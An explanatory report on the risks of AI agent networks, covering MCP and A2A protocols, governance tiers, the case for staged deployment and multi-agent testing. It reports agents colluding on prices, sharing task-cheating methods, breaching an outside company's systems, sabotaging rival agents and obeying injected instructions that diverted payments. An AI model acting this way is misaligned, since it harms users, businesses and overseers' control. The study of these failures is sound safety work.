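# Before AI agent networks are widely integrated into society: the case for caution, staged deployment, containment and readiness

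## What an agent network is, and how far such networks are already in use

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. An agent network is two or more agents that can affect each other's knowledge or actions. Agents with different owners have begun to interact this way, for instance when a shopper's agent fills in a form that a retailer's agent reads. Some researchers and governments argue for testing and containing such networks, and expanding them in stages, before society depends on them. Judging that argument requires some idea of who can access these networks and how many exist.

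### From one agent to a network

A hypothetical medical clinic uses an AI agent to book appointments. A patient writes that her knee is worse and that she would like to see the same doctor before Friday. The model first proposes looking up who that doctor was. The software around the model turns this proposal into a query to the clinic's records and returns the result to the model as new text. The doctor is fully booked all week, so the model proposes checking the cancellation list. This cycle repeats until the patient has an appointment or the agent passes her to a receptionist.

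Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, treat this loop as the thing that makes an agent an agent. A model that answers one question and stops does not count. They call the software that runs the loop the harness, and it is also where an owner can put an approval step, such as a receptionist who must confirm before the agent cancels anybody's slot. (Words like "plan", they add, describe a pattern in the output and imply nothing about a mind behind it.)

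A second agent matters once it is linked to the first. A link is any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message, a shared file or a payment. If the clinic's booking agent and its staff-rota agent both write to the same calendar, each can disrupt the other's work without the two ever exchanging messages. Links need a shared medium, such as a computer network, a protocol or that calendar. Reid and colleagues call this medium the substrate, and whoever controls it has power over the network that control of a single agent does not give.

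Here, integration means how much an agent network can act on real systems and how much people depend on it. Integration is low at a clinic where an agent suggests appointment times to a receptionist, and high at one that has let its receptionists go and has an agent rebook patients overnight.

Agent networks make many of their connections through two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024, connects an agent to its tools. For example, a small program called an MCP server can give an agent access to the clinic's calendar and list what the agent may do with it. The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable description of its skills. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, and gets back a result or a request for more information.

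MCP and A2A assume different kinds of trust. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the A2A specification, describes MCP as vertical and A2A as horizontal. Whoever runs the agent also controls the tool server, but a remote agent is a peer, and A2A hides its internal state by design. The clinic's agent can therefore send a diagnosis to an insurer's agent and get back the word "covered", but the exchange gives the clinic no way to check what happened to the diagnosis.

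There are other gaps. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) found that neither protocol has a built-in way to trace one job across all the agents that worked on it. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, put three of their own specialist agents behind A2A and described the result in Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. The protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, nor enough about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. (They would choose A2A again.)

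### The clinic in three governance tiers

Reid and colleagues sort agent networks into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. The clinic could be involved in all three tiers in one afternoon.

Under what is called singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Suppose the clinic's booking, reminder and billing agents are the only ones in the network. The clinic writes their instructions, sets their permissions and can switch them all off. Renting an agent from a supplier does not change the tier, because the clinic and supplier then deploy that agent jointly. The network may still show emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that no agent shows alone, and the record of one patient's case may be scattered across three agents' logs. But the clinic owns all the logs and has the authority to change the system.

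Federated governance begins when the insurer's agent joins under an agreement that sets message formats, liability and a way to settle disputes. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because an international framework covers both. The clinic still controls its own agent and can rely on the contract, but it cannot see the model, instructions or logs of the insurer's agent. It also cannot stop that agent, or take back a patient's data on its own authority after sharing it.

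Agents that share a common format can still interpret the same data differently. For example, a clinic and an insurer may both use a field labelled "authorised". The clinic could take it to mean that the insurer will pay, while the insurer means only that this type of treatment qualifies. The patient could then be billed even though each agent acted correctly on its own interpretation.

Then a patient's personal agent contacts the clinic through its public booking page. This is an open environment, with no common authority. The clinic may not know whose agent this is, what instructions it has, whether someone has tampered with it, or even whether it is an agent. Good behavior over a few exchanges is weak evidence that it is safe, because a hostile agent can imitate good behavior. Reid and colleagues therefore advise treating any such party as a possible adversary, even if it seems cooperative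 at first.

Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, though they warn that it is easy to do so without noticing. In a sense, the clinic made this choice when it put its agent on a public web page. An owner may classify a system as singular governance because it expects people to use it. Once a patient sends an agent instead, the network includes an agent that the clinic does not govern. The network counts as federated if the patient has logged in and the clinic can rely on her to keep to its terms of use, and as open otherwise. The booking agent's code is the same in either case, and the clinic may see nothing unusual.

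### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies failures by how far the agents' goals coincide and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal cannot align their behaviour to reach it. Hammond and colleagues showed this in a small driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Either convention works among drivers who share it. When the two models were put on the same road, both had the goal of letting an ambulance through, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

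Conflict here means any case where agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. An everyday example from the survey is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Similarly, personal agents might each hold appointments at five clinics, serving their own patients faithfully but filling the waiting lists with people who will never come.

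Collusion is cooperation between parties when others need them to compete. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software. Economists found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, which Hammond and colleagues read as strong evidence that the programs had adapted to keep prices high together. That conclusion is inferred from the margins. If it is right, collusion doesn't require sophisticated software, since these programs were far simpler than language models, but we still don't know how often newer agents would collude. An equivalent case would be two rival clinics whose booking agents drift to the same high fee for a private appointment.

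The driving experiment used models that are now old, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' goals, and a more capable agent may pursue its goals harder. Some failures fall outside all three categories, such as when a hijacked agent passes malicious instructions to other agents. The survey covers these under security.

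### How much of this exists

Agent networks, at least those set up deliberately, are less widely used than the publicity for agents would suggest. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups (they thank ten by name, so the sample is small). Most business use fell into two patterns.

One kind of agent was the internal assistant for coding, research or scheduling, whose output a colleague can review or a program can test. The other was the outward-facing agent with a narrow job and strict guardrails, such as answering customers from a fixed handbook. Agents were rarely designed to coordinate with each other, except in coding tools, which start several worker agents on parts of a task. Some customer-service systems pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist, but often only one agent is active at a time and it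 receives the whole conversation, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Agents inside a firm sometimes interacted through shared documents and calendars without anyone having planned it.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in January 2026, can check in to flights, deal with customer-service systems and manage personal accounts. Consumers can install it themselves, while a company that wants a similar agent has to get approval from its risk and compliance staff first.

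*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reports interviews with people at twelve companies, one of which had pipelines of several agents in production. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, a partner at the consultancy Emerton Data described clients who were still building single-task agents. His firm used MCP heavily but did not yet use A2A much.

The promoters of A2A report wider use. In *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), the Linux Foundation, which hosted the project, counted more than 150 supporting organisations in April, up from about 50 a year earlier, and claimed production use in supply chains, finance and insurance. Both accounts can be true, because an organisation can support a standard, and a cloud provider can build it in, long before much traffic runs over it. In November Rijo (2026),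 in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, an explainer in the marketing trade press, put the number of AI firms using the protocol at 5 of 22.

Newer figures exist for agents that visit websites, mostly from companies that sell software to detect them. The growth is steep:

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DataDome | Requests from agents that operate a web browser | 12.5 million in August 2026, 58.2 million in September |
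| HUMAN Security | Agent requests to the sites and apps it protects | October about 8 times August |
| Telltale Bot | Share of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days to late November | 0.2% |

Much of the rise came from Muse, a personal agent from Meta that works from its own computer in the cloud. Meta launched it in September, and by October it made 59% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security saw, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. Even without Muse, DataDome's count more than tripled in a month, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026).

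The estimate that AI agents make up 0.2% of visitors comes from Packer (2026), *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*. Packer runs Telltale Bot, which has a few dozen customers, and his sample is small and leans towards sites that already have trouble with bots. But he sells agent detection, so such a low figure does not help his business, which makes it more credible. He also found that bots of all kinds made up 44% of the traffic, and people often mistake figures like that for agent traffic. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the world's web traffic, put automated page requests at 57.5% in June, but that figure does not isolate agents either, as *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging automated visitors, notes.

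Most of these agents browse and leave. HUMAN Security found that 85% of agent requests in October went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout and payment pages. Microsoft's analytics service Clarity, whose study Packer discusses, found that a quarter of agent sessions reached a checkout and a fifth submitted a form. These findings are more consistent than they look, because HUMAN Security counted single requests and Clarity counted whole visits, which can contain dozens of requests.

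None of these figures counts messages between agents. If Muse fills in the clinic's web form and the booking agent reads it, the two agents are linked, but the statistics record only another website visit. A question about cover that the clinic's agent sends to the insurer's agent over A2A isn't recorded at all. Estimates of how many agent networks are in use, and how many messages they carry, are therefore mostly guesswork.

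There is better evidence on what agents can do to the systems they reach. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, examined 177,436 publicly available MCP tools and separated those that only read or analyse from those that change something, such as a file, an inbox or a bank balance. Tools that change things rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The study estimated use from downloads, which do not prove that an agent ever called the tool. Software work made up 90% of downloads, and financial transactions were a small but fast-growing part.

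These studies cover one half of integration, agents acting on real systems. None of them measured the other half, how far people have come to depend on agents. A clinic that connected its booking agent to an insurer's agent at the end of 2026 would be an early adopter, though some of its patients' agents might well have been using its web form for months.

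## Deciding whether to hold back: the arguments for caution and for speed

An insurer offers to connect its approvals agent to the clinic's booking agent. The clinic could connect everything on Monday, try the connection with a few patients first, or decline. Few people who argue for caution want the clinic to decline for good. They want it to start small and keep a way back, and their argument goes roughly like this:

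1. Agents that are each safe do not add up to a safe network.
2. Some failures show only when people use the network.
3. Such failures can spread faster than people respond.
4. Wide integration is hard to undo.

Therefore integration should proceed in steps that the people in charge can reverse.

The premises depend on each other. If wide integration were easy to undo, the clinic could connect everything and disconnect it when something broke. If laboratory tests could find every failure, the clinic could wait for the results and then switch everything on at once. Different people hold different parts of the argument, and there is a decent objection to each part.

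### Safe agents in an unsafe network

Hammond and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safe agents make a safe network. Agents can do exactly what their owners want and still conflict, because the owners want different things. A group of agents can have abilities or goals that no member has. And errors that are acceptable in one agent can compound across many.

Small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose it takes 20 steps to get one patient's treatment approved and booked, some by the clinic's agent and some by the insurer's, and each step works 99% of the time. If the steps fail independently, all 20 work with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so almost one patient in five encounters an error, even though every agent would pass a test that required 99% reliability on each step. For the whole chain to work 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

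The clinic may not know how reliable each step is. According to a notice from the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, with others, want developers to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

That calculation assumed that agents fail independently, but agents that share a model, a design or a data source can fail together, which is called correlated failure. Suppose 1,000 clinics use copies of one booking agent, and there is a 1% chance that the agent has a flaw that makes it misread a new insurance form. Every copy would share the flaw, so there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 clinics fail on the same morning. If each clinic had instead built its own agent, with an independent 1% chance of a flaw, about ten clinics would fail on average, and almost never more than 25. The chance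 of all 1,000 failing would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

The expected number of failures is ten either way, so an average error rate doesn't distinguish the two cases. Patients can, though. When ten clinics are down they can go to the one next door. (Real agents fall somewhere in between, since different companies often build on the same underlying model.)

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, describe another way for good agents to make a bad network. A hundred fishing boats hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back and ten carry on, and only those ten have a catch to sell that afternoon, so fewer boats may turn back next time. Bariach and Law worry that AI agents will face the same incentives with no harbourmaster, fines or reputations to restrain them. They call a population of agents an "unruly swarm" if aligning each agent (training it to act on human values) does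 not make their joint behaviour predictable. The parable is not evidence, but it shows that a population can get worse without any change in its well-behaved members, because the others make up a growing share of it.

Before the financial crisis, regulators made the mistake of examining individual banks and not the system they formed. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (2026) compares that approach with the European Union's AI Act, which centres on evaluating individual models.

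The best objection is that a network may be easier to govern than one very capable system. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), who are themselves worried about agent networks, suggest this in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper. A single model's reasoning is opaque, but somebody can log, tax or block the messages and payments that pass between agents. A network can also include checks, whereas the 82% figure assumes that no one catches any errors. If a checking agent caught nine errors in ten and those errors were then fixed, each step would fail only 0.1% of the time and the whole chain would work about 98% of the time.

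This is right but incomplete, because somebody needs the power to set the rules, and no one has it when an unknown patient's agent arrives through the public web page. The checks also need to be independent of what they check. A copy of the booking agent would probably misread the same insurance form. A modest form of the premise still holds, which is that safe agents do not guarantee a safe network, although a well-designed network can be safer than the agents in it.

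### Failures that show only in use

Hammond and colleagues complain that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. In a 2025 *Nature* comment, *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues make a similar complaint about static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. They ask for tests that reflect how people will use agents, including attacks by hired testers in a sandbox (a controlled environment that limits what the agents can reach), long-running studies such as randomised trials, and early access for a few trusted users.

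Use can reveal problems that a good test misses, partly because a network's behaviour depends on who joins it. If three patients have the personal agents that each hold appointments at five clinics, the clinics lose a few slots and no one notices. If 3,000 do, hardly anyone else can book. The agents are the same in both cases, but testing one or three of them would not show the problem.

Taken alone, however, the claim that some failures show only in use favours starting early, because no one learns about those failures from a clinic that waits. The case for caution therefore depends on its other premises. If failures spread quickly and are hard to undo, it is better to learn about them with 50 patients than with 50,000.

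A sceptic might also say that the tests are too small, and that experiments on large groups of connected agents would find these failures before the public met them. Social Europe recounts that, during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI in July 2026, around 1,200 agents came to communicate through infrastructure they happened to share. Agents from these evaluations eventually got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Large tests can therefore reveal collective behaviour before any customer meets it, as the sceptic argues, but a test of this size can also harm an outside company, as this one did.

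### Failures that outrun the response

Artificial systems can now coordinate at machine speed while human institutions investigate afterwards, according to War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (2026). The usual safeguard is to have a person approve anything important. Tomašev and colleagues think this is necessary but doubt it is enough, because agents may interact too often for people to keep up, and a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm its human checkers.

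Even a modest number of agents can overwhelm a human reviewer. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request can handle 960 in an eight-hour day. If 1,000 agents each ask for approval once an hour, they produce 8,000 requests in that time. Their owners could hire nine reviewers, which may use up whatever the agents saved, or keep one, who learns to approve requests without checking them.

People also respond slowly because they find out late. In May 2026, OpenAI agents began using a German-language programmers' wiki to exchange ways to cheat on their tasks, and they made more than 15,000 edits to it. OpenAI knew for weeks and told no one, according to *Rogue Agents No Longer A Theory. World Must Regulate Agentic AI Now*, an NDTV opinion piece that draws on Reuters reporting. If the insurer's agent goes wrong, the clinic can respond only after the insurer notices and decides to tell it.

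One objection is that machines can do the responding. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers, automatic rules that slow or halt agents when a measured quantity passes a limit, for example when transactions between agents suddenly jump. Stock exchanges already use them. This weakens the premise considerably, but someone still has to choose the quantity and the limit in advance, which requires knowing what the network's normal activity looks like. A limit that the clinic set from a quiet Thursday's traffic would shut down its bookings on Monday morning. So even a planner who relies on circuit breakers has a reason to run the network at small scale first, if only to calibrate them.

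Failures also need connections between agents in order to spread. Businesses rarely design their agents to coordinate with one another, as Reid and colleagues found, so there are fewer such connections than the publicity suggests. This is the situation in 2026, and current plans to connect agents would change it.

### Integration that is hard to undo

A clinic can give one application an off switch, but the entrepreneur Faisal Hoque says in *The Rise of the AI-Enabled Agentic Internet*, in Communications of the ACM, that nobody can build one for a whole connected network.

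Even a working off switch may be of little use. Social Europe points out that each decision to hand a task to an agent can be sensible, but together these decisions leave people with formal authority and little actual control. For example, a clinic might hand over reminders, then rebooking, then insurance approvals, saving money each time. If, two years later, the receptionists have left and nobody remembers how to reach the insurer by phone, the clinic can still turn the agents off, but it can't book appointments without them.

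This problem is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could change it cheaply but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, they have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, when Eon's engineers tried the A2A protocol, it did not carry the identity of the person making the request. Adding that today would be a nuisance for the protocol's supporters, but it would be much harder after every clinic and insurer has built its systems around the old format. Gabriel and colleagues do not mention Collingridge, but they make a related point that people are now designing the basic architecture of agents and the infrastructure that governs them.

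Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out wrong. This is more or less the conclusion of the argument for caution, and legal scholars have reached a similar one. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues for keeping options open. It assumes, among other things, that AI may bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that no one knows what its capabilities, benefits and risks will be, and that governments will have to oversee it to some degree. Keeping options open does not mean waiting. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, warns that "delay carries its own risks", even though uncertainty makes it tempting.

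One could object that all successful technologies are hard to undo, and that people come to depend on them mostly because they work. Nobody could switch off the electricity grid now, for example, and hardly anyone wants to.

Irreversibility alone is no reason to hold back. It matters when people might discover a large harm after they have lost the ability to respond. It also comes in degrees, and a planner can pay to reduce it. The clinic could keep two receptionists and a staffed phone line for the first year. That would cost two salaries, but a clinic that spends nothing on a fallback like this probably hasn't made its rollout reversible, even if it says it has.

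### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Some of the concern about agent networks is that they could give rise to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tomašev and colleagues define as a system that can perform any task that humans routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that AGI would arrive as a single system, which its developer could test before release. Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork AGI hypothesis is that it may arrive first as a network of many agents, none of which is generally capable alone.

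Preparing a financial report illustrates the idea. One agent takes the job and sends a second to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the figures from the filings, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first puts everything together. Economic pressure would extend this to general capability. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies build cheaper specialists, and protocols such as MCP and A2A let agents find and combine them. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces better software for dividing up tasks, and it might happen without anyone intending it. People could even be part of the network, doing narrow jobs to meet objectives that the network sets itself.

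If the hypothesis is right, evaluating models one at a time could miss AGI, and there might be no clear moment when it arrived. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. The financial report would be weak evidence by this test, because a single good agent with the same four tools could probably write it.

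Progress in single agents is one of several things that would count against the hypothesis, since specialists are worth combining only if no one agent can do the whole job cheaply. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours. METR, an organisation that measures this, has since put one model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). This weakens one reason to expect the network to get there first, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because better agents also make better networks.

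Tomašev and colleagues concede that if deploying and connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and general capability will come later, if it comes this way at all. They expect a slow start in any case, because firms that adopt a technology like electricity first spend years reorganising, and measured productivity dips before it rises. They also warn that if common standards make connecting agents almost free, adoption could outpace safety measures.

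It is also unclear whether agents work well together without being trained to. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging each other, and its researcher Noam Brown called the behaviour "a very difficult thing to train", according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. The result seems to be strong evidence of what one company's agents can do together when trained to cooperate, but it is weak evidence that a clinic's agent, an insurer's agent and a patient's agent would form a capable collective by accident. A company that builds a collective on purpose can also build in safeguards, as Tomašev and colleagues say of deliberate designs.

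The hypothesis is at least partly testable. It is wrong if agents become densely connected and the best teams still do no better than their best member. For now it is a reason to measure what networks can do, but it gives a clinic little reason to turn down an insurer.

### The case for speed

Delay also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. Gabriel and colleagues cite a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI will be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year once agents are in wide use. If that is right, each month of delay costs roughly $220 billion to $370 billion, although the forecast covers all generative AI, not just agent networks. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (2026) gives the example of hospitals, which could use groups of agents to retrieve patient records and coordinate admissions. Without such a network,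 a patient's knee might get worse because nobody matched her to a cancelled appointment, and incident reports would not record that harm.

It is also late to discuss what to do before agents connect, because some already have. In early 2026, OpenClaw agents began talking to one another on Moltbook, a social network for agents, almost as soon as it opened. Mint's *The real danger of autonomous AI* concluded that agents at scale were no longer a future problem. A clinic can postpone connecting to its insurer, but patients will send their agents to its web page regardless. If careful organisations hold back and others don't, the careful ones may have less influence on how the network develops.

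A more fundamental argument is that society will get a slow rollout whether or not anyone plans one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and getting people and firms to adopt those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. A model may improve in a month, but a hospital still has to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator. If agent networks spread this way, people will have time to notice problems and adapt.

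Kapoor and Narayanan applied the same view to policy in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They summarise Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) as largely accepting their account of jobs and growth, but considering AI's dangers abnormal enough to justify restrictions on what companies may sell.

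Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions have serious drawbacks and gain little time, because rival states and openly available models are only months behind the leading models. A policy that depends on keeping capabilities scarce can fail suddenly if somebody finds a cheaper way to train a model. They would put the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which people build partly by dealing with real problems. When worms spread across the early internet, the lasting defence came from companies paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and getting better at repairing it, rather than from restricting access to computers. Programs that find flaws on a scale no human can match have been free to download for years, and they became standard tools for defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that this went smoothly, since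 teenagers were able to take down leading shopping sites for a while.

Advocates of speed can also point to a case where caution would have been a mistake. The United States government put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. An official weighing the dangers beforehand could have predicted which criminals would benefit from encryption, but not which industries would.

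These objections count less against the clinic's pilot than one might think. Kapoor and Narayanan object most to measures that act on anticipated harm, restrict people who did not cause it and bypass the normal process of government. A clinic that tries its own network on 50 patients only acts on anticipated harm. They also concede that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. And if adoption takes decades, as they predict, a three-month pilot adds very little delay, which makes caution easier to justify.

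They concede one gap, which is that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. In a July conference address, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) has since added that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Use can also jump when one company launches a popular agent, as Meta did with Muse. However, most agents on the web still only browse, which falls far short of dependence on them.

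The arguments about forgone benefits and real-world learning are correct, which makes them harder to answer. The clinic loses something by waiting, and whether a pilot is worth that loss depends on how likely the pilot is to find a fault.

### What a pilot is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 92% chance that the clinic's connection to the insurer is sound and an 8% chance that it is faulty. A full rollout gains 100 units if the connection is sound and loses 900 if it is faulty. A pilot delays the benefits, which reduces the gain to 90, but if it catches the fault, the loss is 45 instead of 900. The chance that the pilot catches an existing fault is *d*.

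| Choice | If the network is sound (92%) | If it is unsound (8%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect everyone at once | +100 | −900 | 20 |
| Run a pilot first | +90 | −45 if the pilot catches the fault, −900 if not | 10.8 + 68.4*d* |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of connecting everyone at once is 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 900 = 20. The value of the pilot is 0.92 × 90 − 0.08 × (45*d* + 900(1 − *d*)) = 10.8 + 68.4*d*. A pilot that catches three faults in four (*d* = 0.75) is therefore worth about 62, three times as much as immediate rollout. If *d* is below about 0.13, the pilot is worth less than immediate rollout, because the clinic loses more from the delay than it gains from the few faults the pilot catches.

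The example leaves out false alarms, where a pilot makes a sound network look faulty. If that happened to one sound network in ten and the clinic then abandoned it, the pilot would be worth about 8 less.

It also assumes that the clinic bears the entire loss of 900. Suppose instead that half falls on patients and other clinics, and the clinic ignores that half. By the clinic's own accounting, immediate rollout is then worth 56 and the pilot with *d* = 0.75 is worth about 71. The pilot is still worth more, but by 15 instead of 42, so a manager in a hurry might skip it.

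The answer depends on *d*, which depends on the kind of fault. A pilot with fifty patients would probably reveal that the agents disagree about what "authorised" means. It would not reveal what happens when thousands of personal agents hold appointments they don't need, or anything about a patchwork AGI. These large-scale faults are a big part of what worries people who argue for caution. Faults that appear only at full scale support caution, because they make it more likely that an apparently good network is unsound, but they also weaken the case for pilots, because a pilot will miss them.

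Suppose the clinic takes such faults seriously and lowers its estimate that the network is sound from 92% to 85%. Immediate rollout is now worth −50, while a pilot with *d* = 0.75 is still worth about 38. That puts the pilot 88 ahead of immediate rollout, up from 42, but only 38 ahead of declining, down from 62. If most of the added risk comes from faults that a small trial can't show, *d* might be only 0.1, which would make the pilot worth about −46. At 85%, the clinic should decline the insurer's offer unless it expects its pilot, or a larger trial it can design, to catch at least 46% of faults.

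## Testing a network before it meets the public

A clinic can test its connection to the insurer in simulation to catch faults before they affect patients. The usual test of an AI agent gives it a list of tasks and counts how many it completes. Testing a network requires putting many agents into a shared environment, letting them interact for a while, and measuring what happens to the whole group. Testers must decide which agents take part, what goals the agents have, how long each run lasts, how often to repeat it, and what to measure, and each of these decisions affects which failures the test reveals and which it misses.

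### Which agents take part

The easiest test population to build is many copies of one model, which is also good for exposing correlated failures. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 such agents that started a joint programming project at the same moment. Eighteen of them chose the same name for their working copy of the code, which was harmless. In another experiment, agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million, of which the system accepted 117. Testing a single agent would not reveal that a thousand patients' agents, all looking for cancellations at eight in the morning, could flood the clinic's booking page in the same way.

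Agents in use will probably vary more than copies of one model do in a test. Anthropic expects this because the agents will have different makers and histories. Testing a mixed population can show what happens when agents' conventions clash, but it can also make it hard to tell which agent caused a failure. The driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues avoided this problem by including a comparison group of models without the special training. Those models rarely failed, so the training very likely caused the other models' failures.

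The proportion of greedy agents in a test also matters. Suppose five clinics have 500 free appointments next month, and 300 patients need one each. If 30 of those patients have greedy agents that hold a slot at every clinic, the agents hold 270 + 150 = 420 slots and everyone gets an appointment. If 60 do, the agents try to hold 240 + 300 = 540 slots, and some patients get none. A test with 10% greedy agents would miss the failure that appears at 20%, so the clinics should test several proportions to find where the system breaks.

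Some members of a test network should be hostile. For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which customers' agents order from the agents of restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses put invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors or text that imitated system instructions into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were easy to manipulate, and the imitation instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Scripted attacks like these include only what the tester thought of, so they don't test agents against an attacker who can watch one attack fail and try another.

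An honest member can also do damage by repeating something false. Hammond and colleagues devote a case study to falsehoods and bias spreading through networks of AI systems. A tester can measure this by planting a false statement at one end of a chain and checking what comes out at the other. Anthropic ran a related test in which an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could have noticed the contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. In the clinic, the equivalent would be a patient's agent wrongly reporting that the insurer has already approved the treatment.

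### What the agents are trying to achieve

If all the agents in a test have the same goal, the test can find miscoordination but not conflict or collusion. To find those, the tester has to give agents a reason to compete.

Anthropic had three to eight agents sell an identical product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. The second result is more useful to planners because it shows that blocking private messages does not prevent collusion. The LessWrong post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* reports that cartels also formed in auctions with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds.

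In both experiments, the agents had little to do except set prices. The results show that current models can collude without being told to, but they don't show how often a clinic's agent would collude when its instructions also cover patient care and competition law.

Shared resources are another source of conflict. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Appointments are a similar resource, although unused appointments do not add to the future supply the way uncaught fish do.

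Agents with the same owner can also have conflicting goals. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model worked on one server, each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. All the models soon treated the others' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Over 120 runs per model, 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Greater capability did not reliably help, since the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before agreeing to a truce. A clinic could accidentally create a milder conflict by telling one agent to fill every slot and another to cut the doctors' hours.

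### How long they run

The same experiment shows that the length of a run can change its result. Each run lasted four hours. In some of the Mythos runs, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done, and the three agents agreed on a truce. Testers who ended those runs before the reversal would have recorded a conquest.

Longer runs matter most for agents with memory, because these agents can form habits and grudges. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Each town had ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, and the agents kept diaries and records of their relationships. They could pass laws with 70% of the vote, and an agent that ran out of energy died. All the towns had the same rules against violence, theft, arson and deception, and differed only in the models they used. Four towns used one model each (Claude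 Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

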